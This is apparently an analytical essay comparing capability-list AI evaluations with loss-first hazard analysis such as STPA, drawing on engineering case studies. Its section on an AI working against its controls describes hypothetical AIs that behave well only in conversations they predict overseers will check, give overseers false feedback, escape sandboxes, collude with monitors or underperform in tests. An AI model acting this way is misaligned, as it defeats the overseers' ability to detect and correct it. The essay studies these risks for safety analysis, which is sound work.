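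The trial doesn't show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step. A later analysis of all the tasks combined estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit).

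The tasks were also easier than the real work in some ways, because participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. But a determined group might include people more skilled than the participants, and today's models are better than those of mid-2025. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

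A developer may still be right to add safeguards when a model does well on biology questions, because a false alarm takes up engineering time and blocks some legitimate research, while a missed warning could lead to thousands of deaths. Crossing the threshold is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become.

### Losses without a dangerous capability

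The hospital overdose did not require a dangerous capability. The model did correct arithmetic on a weight in the wrong unit, and two people trusted the result. This kind of over-trust is called automation bias, and Carlucci and colleagues describe automation bias in code review as one way people could lose control of coding agents.

A weak model can also do harm if someone gives it an important job. Suppose an ambulance service uses a small, cheap model to rank emergency calls, and the model gives low priority to one urgent call in 10,000. If the service receives 5 million urgent calls a year, 500 people wait too long for help. The model couldn't help anyone build a weapon, and a more capable one might have ranked the calls correctly.

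Shevlane and colleagues left incompetent models out of their proposal because developers already have tests for accuracy and reliability. That's reasonable for the ambulance service, where a trial on past calls would probably reveal the problem, but such tests are less reassuring for the hospital because its model calculated correctly.

Both examples involve far fewer deaths than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The slow transfer of decisions to machines could be much worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence economies and governments by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need their work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and pay for labour is about 60%. If machines did most of the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state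 that lived on taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Anyone who kept people in charge for those people's own sake would lose out to competitors who didn't.

In this scenario, nobody misuses an AI and no AI needs to deceive or attack anyone. The scenario does depend on capability, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines become more competitive than people in almost every role. But ordinary skills such as accounting don't normally count as dangerous capabilities, so Premise 3 still holds.

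Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow path. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions include manipulation, cyberattacks and surveillance. Each could fall short of what anyone would call catastrophic, and the harm would come from their combined effect. A capability list would include some of the abilities behind these disruptions, so her account supports premise 2 more than premise 3.

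A model that could do almost every job would probably have crossed the thresholds for automated AI research first, so a broad capability test would still give a warning. But the responses attached to those thresholds are meant for other losses. Better security for a model's weights, for example, wouldn't restore lost wages. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places much of the management of gradual loss of control downstream of the model, in how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that making individual AI systems do what their designers intend wouldn't be enough.

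In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that events would unfold this way. He objects that both slow scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice, people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. For example, workers might strike, or voters might elect a party that promises to keep people in certain jobs.

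Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, arguing that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and culture, from which opposition would have to come. Jedlička still seems right that a smooth decline is too simple a forecast. But his objection is about how likely the outcome is, and premise 3 only requires that it could happen.

Jedlička's alternative even supports the premise that a list of capabilities leaves hazards out. He argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause a severe social upheaval, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money. Kulveit and colleagues describe a less dramatic version, in which people and companies stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over. In both cases the damage could begin before any model has the ability people expect, and no test of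 an existing model would detect it.

### What passing every test shows

Few people would dispute that a list of capabilities leaves hazards out. Shevlane and colleagues called model evaluation necessary but "not sufficient" in the same paper that popularised the list, and they warned that too much faith in the results could lead developers to release risky models. People who defend capability lists can also argue that these omissions aren't a defect, because the lists are meant to warn of the worst harms and were never meant to cover every hazard.

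This is a good defence against the hospital and ambulance examples, which other tests and regulators can deal with. It's weaker against the slow scenarios, because the harm they describe is as bad as anything on the list. Shevlane and colleagues count the "widespread disempowerment of publics" as an extreme risk. Without claiming that they were smaller, they set aside risks that depend especially heavily on wider social and economic forces because testing a model reveals less about them.

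The defence also works only if people treat the list as a set of tripwires. Tests can support the claim that a model can't give a novice meaningful help with a known biological weapon. The claim that the model is safe to release is much larger, and a developer who infers it from those tests is treating the list as a complete list of hazards.

The value of a clean set of results depends on how much of the risk the list covers. Suppose that listed capabilities account for 60% of the probability of a severe loss, and that passing the tests rules out nine-tenths of that part. The remaining probability is 46% of the original, made up of the 40% that the list doesn't cover and the 6% that the tests don't rule out. If the list covered 95% of the risk, only 14.5% would remain. Both results are useful, but they would justify very different decisions about release. Nobody knows the real share, and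 more tests of the listed capabilities can't measure it.

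## Whether starting from losses would find the missing hazards

Even if a list of capabilities leaves hazards out, starting from losses might not find them. It would do so only if four further premises hold:

1. Losses are fewer than the ways of causing them, and they change less.
2. Each step of the analysis covers every possibility.
3. The analyst can foresee what the system might do.
4. Somebody can control the system.

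All four are partly true. The first holds up best and the last worst.

### Losses change less than attacks do

Computer security offers a precedent. Security teams often begin by asking who might attack them and how, but they may remain vulnerable when attackers change their methods. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, proposed shifting the analysis from threats to the system structure that lets them cause losses. Leveson (2020), in *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, similarly wants security to cover more than protecting information and keeping intruders out.

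In the hospital with the ambiguous scale, an attacker who changed a child's recorded weight from 20 to 44 would give the pharmacist the same false belief as the missing unit did. A team that starts from threats might deal with the attacker and never think about the form, while a team that starts from the overdose can treat both as ways the dose could be wrong for the child. The pharmacist could catch either error by comparing the weight with the child's age.

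*Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering* (Oberhaus, 2025) reports that engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, similarly concluded after years of closing security holes in energy infrastructure that they could never patch every vulnerability. In 2016 they began developing a method in which engineers assume that a skilled and determined attacker will get into the network, then work out what they must still prevent the attacker from doing.

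*CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) explains how the method begins. At an electricity company, for example, the team assumes that the attacker already has passwords, expert knowledge and the right equipment. The team then sets a threshold for an unacceptable event, such as an outage on the transmission network that costs more than $1 million to repair. It lists events that would cross the threshold, removes any that nobody could cause digitally, and scores the rest by severity, without considering how likely an attack is.

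In their worked example, a new power plant's control system lost power, two oil pumps didn't start, and a turbine lost all its lubricating oil. Repairs cost $12 million and the plant lost $30 million in income. The team rated the event from 0 to 5 on six criteria and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 3. The area affected (1), the duration (5) and the number of systems involved (3) had a weight of 3. Confidence in the repaired system (3) and safety (1) had a weight of 2, and cost (3) had a weight of 1:

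3 × (1 + 5 + 3) + 2 × (3 + 1) + 1 × 3 = 38

The event scored 54% of the maximum of 70. Nobody had attacked this plant. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to consider accidents as well as attacks, to avoid overlooking subtler kinds of sabotage. A team can therefore identify an event worth preventing before knowing of any attack that would cause it.

The team then looks for choke points, places that many attacks have to pass through. Suppose there are 20 known ways into a gas company's network, and all of them lead through one workstation before they reach the pumps. Securing the workstation blocks all 20 and any unknown route that leads through it, but not routes that bypass it. The best protection ensures that no digital attack can cause the physical damage, for example with a mechanical relief valve that no computer can override.

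Oberhaus reports that in one project with a natural gas company, the team examined thousands of miles of pipeline and narrowed the threat to a handful of compressor stations and digital devices. This suggests that starting from losses can focus the analysis. But the account comes from the laboratory that developed the method, and a short list doesn't show that the team found every hazard.

Losses are stable for AI too. Any list written in 1950 would have included "loss of life", although nobody then was worried about a language model helping to make a virus. But a list of losses is short partly because its entries are so broad. A capability-first team could also write a short, stable list with the single entry "can do anything a person can do", and would still have to work out what to test. A short list of losses likewise leaves most of the analysis to the later steps.

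People also tend not to list things they have never been at risk of losing. Before software could clone voices, few people would have listed the ability to recognise a relative on the phone. Such additions to the list are probably much rarer than new methods of attack, so the first premise mostly holds.

### Complete only within the map

In the handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim completeness for more than the four types of unsafe command. They write that because STPA includes software and human operators, it ensures that the analysis includes "all potential causal factors in losses". That is too strong, because analysts can cover only the losses, the boundary and the control structure they have chosen.

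*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, by Steve Barrett and four colleagues, analyzes a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chats for bomb threats. The analysis lists one loss, a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and one hazard, an unidentified bombing threat. Privacy comes up only as a possible cause of that hazard, in a scenario where the agent has learned to value privacy and so fails to flag some plots. Because a breach of privacy isn't among the losses, a team could check every command against all four types of unsafe control action and never ask whether the agent might expose an innocent person's messages.

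One row of their results mentions people harmed by false alarms, but the list of losses doesn't. So analysts can notice a missing loss during the analysis, and STPA lets them go back and add it, though nothing in the four types requires them to.

The system boundary matters just as much. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Cars on a ferry move this way, so when the ferries reached port, nobody could drive the rental cars off, and the ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Leveson and Thomas use this as another example of an accident without a failed component, but it also shows a difficulty with their advice to draw the boundary around whatever the designers partly control. The rental company controlled the device and the ferry operator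 controlled the ferries, so each could have followed the advice and left out what the other controlled.

The map can omit a controller even if its boundary is right. Suppose a team finds seven commands and checks each against the four types, which makes 28 checks. If the team has overlooked a contractor who can give three more commands, it has missed 12 checks. Its table looks complete, but the team has done only 28 of 40 checks, or 70%, and can't calculate that percentage because it doesn't know about the contractor.

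Some hazards also come from connections that aren't commands or feedback. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture purely physical relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire would spread between them. Connections like these are harder to see in AI systems. A control structure may show an agent and its monitor as separate boxes even though both are copies of one model and tend to overlook the same mistakes.

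Barrett and colleagues are more careful than the handbook, writing that, to their knowledge, no hazard analysis technique, including STPA, can guarantee finding every hazard and every route to loss of control. A control structure is still easier to check for omissions than a list of capabilities. A reviewer can point to any box and ask who else can give it commands, but has no similar way to work out what is missing from a list of nine capabilities.

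### Capability knowledge comes back in

In another of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead, which apparently nobody knew it could do.

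An analyst who started from the loss of an aircraft would quickly have reached the hazard, a live missile fired at a friendly plane. STPA would then have led the analyst to ask how the weapons system might respond wrongly to a correct command. But someone would have had to know about the substitution to answer that. An engineer could have looked it up in the missile software's design. Nobody writes a full specification of what a language model can do, so developers have to find out by testing it.

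Suppose a company runs a coding agent inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from other computers. If the analysts believe the agent can't find new security flaws, they probably won't draw an arrow from the agent to the outside world in their diagram. An analyst who knew that OpenAI's Astra had found unreported flaws in a browser engine would add the arrow and ask who would notice if the agent got out.

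Barrett and colleagues include this mistake among their causes of loss of control. People may underestimate an AI because it has developed new abilities or deliberately did badly in tests, and then give it safeguards designed for a weaker system. They may also overestimate an AI and rely on it for a job it can't do. A loss-first team can therefore write down "the model is more capable than we think" without knowing which abilities they have underestimated. That gives the team something useful to investigate, but it doesn't tell them which safeguard to strengthen.

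The team could instead assume the worst, as Idaho's engineers do when they give the attacker every password. Taken literally, this would mean treating the AI as able to do anything its access allows, and few companies would then let it do much useful work. The Idaho method itself departs from this assumption in its third phase, when the engineers work out what an attacker would need to know, acquire and reach to cause the damage. For example, an attacker might have to buy the same model of controller and take it apart. Freeman and colleagues advise concentrating on the most plausible attacks rather than getting caught up in "the countless possibilities". Judging which attacks are plausible requires knowing what attackers can do.

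Starting from losses postpones the question of capability but doesn't remove it. The delay helps by making the question more specific. Instead of asking whether the model is good at hacking, analysts ask whether it can get out of a particular sandbox without setting off a particular alarm.

### An AI that works against its controls

Barrett and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply STPA to an AI that resists control. They take one simple loop, in which people oversee a system containing an AI by sending it commands and receiving information back. For each part of the loop, they list AI-specific causes of loss of control. An analyst at the fourth step of STPA can use the list as prompts.

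| Part of the loop | Some AI-related causes |
|---|---|
| How people choose commands | They depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax the rules because nothing has gone wrong yet; they react too slowly |
| What people believe about the system | Tests didn't reveal that the AI has a different goal; the AI is more or less capable than they think |
| The system containing the AI | The AI obeys only when a command suits its own goals |
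| Commands and feedback | The AI treats its real overseers as impostors; it gives them false information |

In one scenario from the chat-monitoring example, the AI predicts which conversations its overseers will check and behaves well only in those. Suppose the AI mishandles 200 conversations out of 10,000 and the overseers check 5%. If the errors are random, the sample will contain about ten of them. If the AI correctly predicts which conversations will be checked, the sample will contain none, and the overseers will conclude that the system works perfectly. One remedy that follows from the analysis is to keep the AI from learning how people choose the sample.

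Someone still had to think of that trick, though. "The feedback is false" covers every possible deception, but a company needs to know which reports to distrust and how to check them. People can anticipate some of the tricks an AI might use, but probably a smaller share as the AI becomes more capable than they are. Barrett and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive. They also leave out malicious people, AI agents from outside the system, and interactions among AI agents within it, so the list doesn't cover an agent that colludes with its monitor.

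### A system that nobody could control

An AI might be so capable that no arrangement of people and software could constrain it. Barrett and colleagues say STPA has already worked on cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive managing thousands of employees who together know far more. They concede that AI may differ in its speed and in how widely it can deceive people. The comparison also seems weak because employees have different interests, can report one another, and are all subject to the law, while a thousand copies of one model might share the same aims and have no reason to report each other.

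Barrett and colleagues argue that trying to draw a control structure is useful even if none could work, because the exercise could show designers that the system they are considering is uncontrollable and that they therefore shouldn't build it. This is a good argument when the analysis visibly fails. If an AI could do irreversible harm in two seconds and nobody can find a way to slow it down or block the harm in advance, the designers have learned something important before building it.

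An analysis that appears to succeed is more dangerous, because it can give the team a false reason to proceed. A team might draw a structure in which every command has an owner and every hazard has a constraint, and the AI might still defeat it by a method nobody on the team could have imagined. The reply also goes beyond the stated purpose of Barrett and colleagues' framework. They don't try to answer whether anyone should train or deploy more capable systems, and they call it an open question whether the framework applies to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence.

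Knowing that a system is uncontrollable may not stop people from building it or keeping it running, either. In one of their own scenarios, people recognise that they should take an AI offline but refuse because their business, or a public service, depends on it.

A structure that works today can also weaken. Barrett and colleagues, citing Leveson's earlier work, describe how organisations become complacent when nothing goes wrong. A system with a 10% chance of a serious accident each year will go two years without one 81% of the time, compared with 98% for a system with a 1% chance. Two years without an accident are therefore very weak evidence that the company has the safer system, but a manager who finds the controls expensive may treat that record as proof. The paper recommends regular audits and a review of the controls whenever the system changes.

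### Harms with no common controller

Some harms come from many organisations acting at once. Suppose 50 banks each use an AI that sells shares when prices fall by 5%. The rule might protect any one bank, but if all 50 sell together, prices fall much further. Each AI has done what its bank wanted. A bank's analysts could foresee the crash as part of a worst-case environment, but they couldn't write a constraint for the other 49 banks.

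An analyst at a financial regulator could draw the boundary around the whole market and would see that the banks need a common controller. Stock exchanges already act as one when they halt trading after a sharp fall. If exchanges had no such power, the analyst would find a hazard that nobody could act on, which would be useful for a government to know.

Gradual disempowerment is harder to map. The obvious common controller is the government, but in that scenario the government responds less and less to its citizens, so the map would have to show the controller gradually becoming part of the hazard. Several governments might also have to agree on the constraints, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that they may fail to because they have different values and information about the risks.

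The paper doesn't analyse such cases. It excludes systems with no single controller and harms that arise between separate systems, and it treats regulators only as a source of rules that may be missing or inadequate. The Idaho method similarly allows companies to exclude anything they don't control, such as the water supply. That is sensible for one company, but if every company does it, nobody analyses the parts between them.

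### Which missed hazards to expect it to find

The four premises fail in different cases, so loss-first analysis should be good at finding some of the hazards that capability lists miss and bad at finding others.

| Hazard missing from a capability list | Should a loss-first team find it? |
|---|---|
| Two people each rely on the other to check | Yes, if both are on the map |
| A weak model has a job beyond its ability | Yes, if the team asks what happens when the model is wrong |
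| A model becomes dangerous when someone gives it more access or more attempts | Yes, if the team knows roughly what the model can do |
| An AI deceives the people overseeing it | The possibility, yes; the particular trick, often not |
| A model has an ability that nobody suspects | Usually not, though a constraint may block the harm anyway |
| Many companies' decisions add up to a disaster | Not from inside one company; perhaps from a government's point of view |
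| Nobody listed the loss | Only by luck, when a later step brings it to mind |

Starting from losses helps most with ordinary mistakes in how people and software rely on each other. Finding these mistakes takes no unusual foresight about the model, but a developer testing the model alone would have little chance of finding them.

Both approaches struggle to find an ability that nobody suspects, because a capability-first team won't have a test for it and a loss-first team won't have included it in its analysis. But the loss-first team can sometimes protect people without knowing about the ability, by placing a constraint close to the loss. A relief valve stops a tank from bursting whether the excess pressure comes from a faulty sensor, a hacker or an AI with a skill nobody has tested for. In the hospital, a pharmacist who won't release more than a safe dose for a child of that age gives similar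 protection. It is much harder to think of a constraint that would protect a population's influence over its own government in this way.

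## What loss-first analyses have found in practice

Engineers have used STPA for more than a decade, mostly on aircraft, nuclear plants and cars, so there is some evidence about what it finds. Much of that evidence comes from people who developed or teach the method. The most informative studies are those in which different people analysed the same system, some with STPA and others with another method, and neither group knew which flaws would later turn up.

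### One braking system, two methods

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared STPA with FMEA, which starts from the ways each component could fail. They applied both methods to a forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver about an obstacle and brakes automatically if the driver doesn't react. They wanted a new comparison partly because people involved in developing STPA had done the earlier comparisons between it and methods like FMEA.

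Sulaman had already analysed the system with STPA for a previous study. Beer, who had experience with safety-critical systems, then did the FMEA from the same documents without looking at the STPA results. They didn't time the work precisely, but estimated that both analyses took about the same amount of time.

STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Two of the STPA entries were broad enough to match two FMEA entries each, so merging the matches left 30 distinct hazards. Both methods found 11 of these, STPA alone found 11, and FMEA alone found 8. (A diagram in the paper gives 9 for STPA alone, but the list of matches gives 11.) Sulaman and Beer also sorted the hazards by type, and some belong to more than one type.

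| Type of hazard | Only STPA (11) | Both (11) | Only FMEA (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Whole system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Sulaman and colleagues concluded that STPA and FMEA deliver similar results. STPA did better on interactions, as its developers claim it should, but only by five hazards to three. Its main advantage was in explaining causes. For most hazards it listed more of them, including late or missing signals, while the FMEA often listed only "software failure" or something similar.

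Each method missed hazards that the other found. Only STPA found that the car might brake when it didn't need to. STPA prompts analysts to look for this because one of its four types of unsafe command is a command given when it shouldn't be. Only FMEA found that an attacker could impersonate one of the car's sensors, and that the brakes might fail to switch from automatic to manual control. An STPA should have found the failure to switch, because analysts look for correct commands that have no effect in the last step. The omission may therefore be due to the analyst rather than the method.

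Neither analysis found any human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this is because the system involves little human input. But a driver can press the brake pedal during automatic braking, which switches the system off for that emergency. If the car then relies on the driver's own braking, a driver who presses too gently might hit something that the system would have avoided.

The STPA also rated a missing collision warning as "negligible", on the grounds that the automatic brakes would still prevent a crash. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to dismiss an unsafe command just because a safeguard exists. Here, the warning and the brakes both depend on the same component's estimate of the danger, so an error in that estimate could leave the driver with neither.

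FMEA has the practical advantage of ranking its results. The analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. The failure to switch to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80, the highest in the analysis. An attack scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15, despite equal severity, because Beer judged it very unlikely. Sulaman and colleagues warn that the ranking can mislead in cases like this.

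The difference between 22 and 21 means little, because the STPA entries are mostly unsafe commands, such as a missing brake signal, while the FMEA entries are component failures. Leveson and Thomas would probably call neither a hazard. They might write "the car is too close to an obstacle to stop", and most of the 30 entries would be ways of reaching that state.

The overlap between the lists gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both methods missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. FMEA found 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and STPA found 11 of those 19, or 58%. If STPA also found 58% of all hazards, there were about 38 (22 ÷ 0.58), and neither method found about eight of them. The real number is probably higher, because this calculation assumes that the two methods miss hazards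 independently, whereas obvious hazards are easy to find with either.

### Flaws that earlier teams had missed

Other comparisons are much more favourable to STPA. Sulaman and colleagues describe two, both by groups that included STPA's developers. Ishimatsu and colleagues applied STPA to a Japanese cargo spacecraft whose builders had used fault trees to get it certified. They found every cause listed in the fault trees, plus others in the software and in how the parts fitted together. Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft over the ocean change altitude more often, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses.

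*A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis for systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy parts. In functional hazard analysis, analysts consider what would happen if each function of a system failed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a project with a better design. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes how about 20 specialists from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and tried it on real systems that had already been through the standard safety process. Over 80% of the specialists had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment. They then compared their results with safety problems that had emerged when the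 systems were in use. Neither they nor the original teams had known about these problems when they did their analyses.

According to Thomas and Van Houdt, the participants found real flaws in design, requirements, operations and human interactions that the original teams had overlooked. The participants didn't know the answers, so hindsight can't explain this. The result is more impressive because they had only just learned the method.

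The comparison is still biased toward STPA. A safety problem that appears after certification is nearly always one that the standard analysis missed, since the manufacturer would otherwise have fixed it. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and STPA and the standard method would each find 80 of them at random. The manufacturer uses the standard method and fixes 80. The other 20 appear in service, and STPA finds 16 of them. STPA has then found 16 flaws that the standard method missed, and the standard method has found none that STPA missed, even though the two methods are equally good. If the manufacturer had used STPA first, the bias would have favored the standard method by the same amount.

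So the FAA project can't show that STPA is better than the standard process, but it suggests that STPA is a useful addition, because in this example the second analysis reduces the number of remaining flaws from 20 to four. That may be more relevant to AI companies, which already test for dangerous capabilities and are unlikely to stop.

The project's other findings are weaker because they come from surveys and interviews and are mostly opinions, such as "STPA addresses important gaps". Most participants thought STPA would have caught the problems with the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current methods, but by then the causes of the airliner's two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, were well known in aviation. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and Van Houdt was one of the project's sponsors. They acknowledge that the exercises were limited in scope and that nobody applied STPA to a full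 certification project.

An earlier project at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had a similar result and similar weaknesses. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* that 59 staff attended seminars and workshops. They also report that participants used STPA to find real flaws in control systems that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. They conclude that a small team with different backgrounds can get consistent results.

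The section on next steps, which the NRC participants wrote themselves, is more cautious. They worried about the case where a safety system has no backup of a different design and the company's argument for its safety depends largely on having found every significant hazard with STPA or a similar method. The staff wrote that they had no experience using STPA in such a case, didn't know how much the results depended on the analysts' competence, and had no criteria for judging that competence. A regulator that received an STPA from an AI company would have the same difficulty.

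Google has also reported a successful pilot of STPA on its own software. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing these in time would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If "part-time" means half-time, the pilot took five months of one engineer's work, or about five weeks per incident, which is little work if the estimate is right. But the estimate is Google's own, and it depends on a judgement about what would have happened if the defects had been fixed. If the engineers had known about the incidents when they started, they would also have known where to look.

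### Length and cost

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for power companies, compared several methods because its members found traditional failure analysis less effective than they wanted for digital controls in nuclear plants. A meeting summary from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refers to six approaches, including FMEA, fault trees, STPA, and hazard and operability studies, in which a team looks for ways a system could deviate from its intended design. John Thomas was one of EPRI's representatives when it presented the work to an NRC committee in September 2013.

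In the transcript of that meeting, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), project manager Ray Torok explains that an engineer who knows every way a valve can fail still can't say what a failure would do to the plant without knowing how the plant uses the valve. He adds that an analysis that starts from components covers many failures that don't affect safety. Torok suggests using a method that starts from an unwanted event to decide which components deserve a detailed FMEA. A 1,000-page analysis might then shrink to 100 pages, though he says "I don't know" after giving the second number.

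His argument supports starting from losses, but it doesn't favour STPA in particular, because fault trees, his own example, start from an unwanted event too. It also implies that a long list of hazards can be a sign of wasted effort.

Torok also said that software with faults can be safe if something else in the plant detects or contains them, while software without faults can still cause trouble if the requirements were wrong. The committee's chairman, Charles Brown, agreed with the first half. He had never seen anyone deliver code without errors, however much they tested it, yet the systems had worked. Torok's point applies to AI models too. A developer can't expect a large language model to be free of faults, so it helps to know which faults the rest of the system would catch.

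Little good evidence exists on how many hours STPA takes compared with other methods. Sulaman and colleagues found no major difference. Fleming and colleagues argued that STPA should be quicker, because an analyst can stop investigating a cause once there is an effective remedy, whereas an FMEA begins by listing every possible failure.

The effort needed to learn STPA is clearer. Thomas and colleagues mention an 80-hour training course. Their own introduction for the NRC staff was less extensive, and everyone who attended all the sessions met its learning objectives. People who missed a lecture or discussion were confused at first, and the group had to go over those points again. An STPA project should also have an expert facilitator, and Thomas and Van Houdt say this role usually requires years of experience leading large projects. Few people are likely to have that experience and also understand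 frontier AI, so AI companies that wanted to adopt the method quickly would probably have to train their own facilitators.

### Three AI systems

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani et al.) applied STPA to three AI systems that differ in how they learn and in how much people are involved.

| System | Who decides | How Rismani gathered information | A problem she found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning for premature babies in the Netherlands, using linear regression | A doctor, after an alert | A meeting with developers, and a published paper | The doctor doesn't understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong test |
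| Insulin dosing for people with diabetes in Canada, using reinforcement learning | The algorithm, without a person | Monthly meetings with two researchers for eight months | The pump doesn't release enough insulin |
| Image generation for planning videos | An artist, using the model as a tool | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people | Developers set a safety filter so loosely that harmful images get through |

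Some of the results concern the people and processes around the model. In the image-generation case, the safety filter might be poorly designed because the analyst responsible for safety requirements didn't have time to review the training data before launch. In several cases, the people who built a model had no way to send information back to the people who collected its data. Testing the finished model might reveal the effects of these problems, but not why they occurred or who could fix them.

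The analysis of the sepsis warning illustrates the main claim for STPA. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon argue that the model could do well in an audit that examines it alone, even though doctors trust it too much. As an invented example, suppose 50 babies develop sepsis and the model gives an alert for 45 of them. If doctors keep looking for signs of infection in the other five and recognise four, they miss only one, but they miss all five if they stop looking because there was no alert. The model's sensitivity is 90% in both cases.

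STPA needed several changes before it worked well for AI. The first was to broaden the list of losses beyond deaths and injuries. The analysis of the image generator includes loss of creativity and loss of diversity, and the analysis of the sepsis warning includes loss of patient privacy. The researchers recommend that analysts use existing lists of social harms or ask the people affected, because engineers are unlikely to think of all these losses themselves.

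The control structure was harder to adapt, because an AI system's role can change. If doctors are free to ignore the sepsis warning, it is just a source of information, but if the hospital requires them to act on every alert, each alert is effectively a command. That reverses the arrows on the diagram, even though the software is the same. An analyst has to know how people use the system, and may need to draw more than one diagram. Rismani drew nine, three for each system.

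They also added a type of loss scenario that conventional STPA doesn't usually cover, in which a system's abilities change after the analysis and the safeguards don't keep up. This can happen when developers retrain a model or people start using it for something new. Engineers know roughly what an aircraft's brakes can do, and updates don't give the brakes new abilities. Because a frontier model's abilities can change, someone has to repeat part of the analysis after each major change, which adds work.

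Other parts of the method needed little adjustment. The four types of unsafe command applied to all three systems, although timing was often less important than the social setting. For example, the same safety filter threshold could be too loose for one group of users and too strict for another.

These are useful demonstrations, but they don't test whether STPA finds more than another method would. Rismani did the analyses and also judged what the method contributed. She checked the hazards against published research and with experts, which is a sensible way to avoid mistakes, but hazards that pass this check are often already known. Nobody analysed the same three systems with another method. One of the hazards, "The system creates a model or output that does not meet performance requirements", is so broad that almost any method would have produced it.

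The researchers acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's views and suggest that several people analyse the same system and compare their lists. They also point out that STPA treats every relationship as one of control and feedback, which poorly describes colleagues who make a decision together.

Jatho and colleagues (2023), in *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, applied the same theory of safety to prescription-monitoring software, which can flag patients who may be misusing drugs such as opioids. A flag could be statistically reasonable and still lead a doctor to refuse painkillers to someone in severe pain, so an analyst has to look at what doctors do with the software to judge whether it is safe. Like the sepsis warning, this case shows how to carry out such an analysis but not how it compares with others.

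None of Rismani's cases involves an AI agent that writes and runs software. The analyses of AI companies by Mylius and by Carlucci and colleagues come closer to frontier AI.

### From more hazards to fewer accidents

Most of these studies measure success by what the analysts found. That is a reasonable first step, but finding a hazard doesn't protect anyone until someone fixes it. Suppose one team gives a company an unranked list of 40 hazards, and the company fixes five before it runs out of time. Another team finds only 15 but explains which matter most and who should deal with them, and the company fixes ten. The second analysis has probably prevented more harm, but it would score lower in a study that counted hazards.

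It would be hard to test STPA by counting accidents because serious ones are rare. If each AI company averaged one serious incident every two years and STPA halved that rate, researchers would have to follow more than 90 companies with STPA and as many without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There aren't that many frontier developers, and the ones that chose to use STPA might also be more careful in other ways, which would make the method look better than it is.

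Counting how many known flaws each method finds would be easier. But none of these studies gave the same frontier AI system to a loss-first team and a capability-first team, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could compare hazard analysis methods using a realistic copy of an AI company's internal systems, including a coding agent, monitoring software, approval procedures, and people playing the staff. They would randomly assign teams to methods and give every team the same documents, amount of time, and access to the model. The teams would also need equal skill, so each method should have an experienced facilitator.

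Two groups wouldn't be enough, because a simple win for STPA wouldn't show whether its starting point, its wider system boundary or its theory of accidents had helped. Four groups could separate them:

| Group | Starts from | Examines | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dangerous capabilities | The model | Threat models and capability tests |
| B | Dangerous capabilities | The model and the company around it | Threat models and capability tests |
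| C | Losses | The model and the company around it | Fault trees |
| D | Losses | The model and the company around it | STPA |

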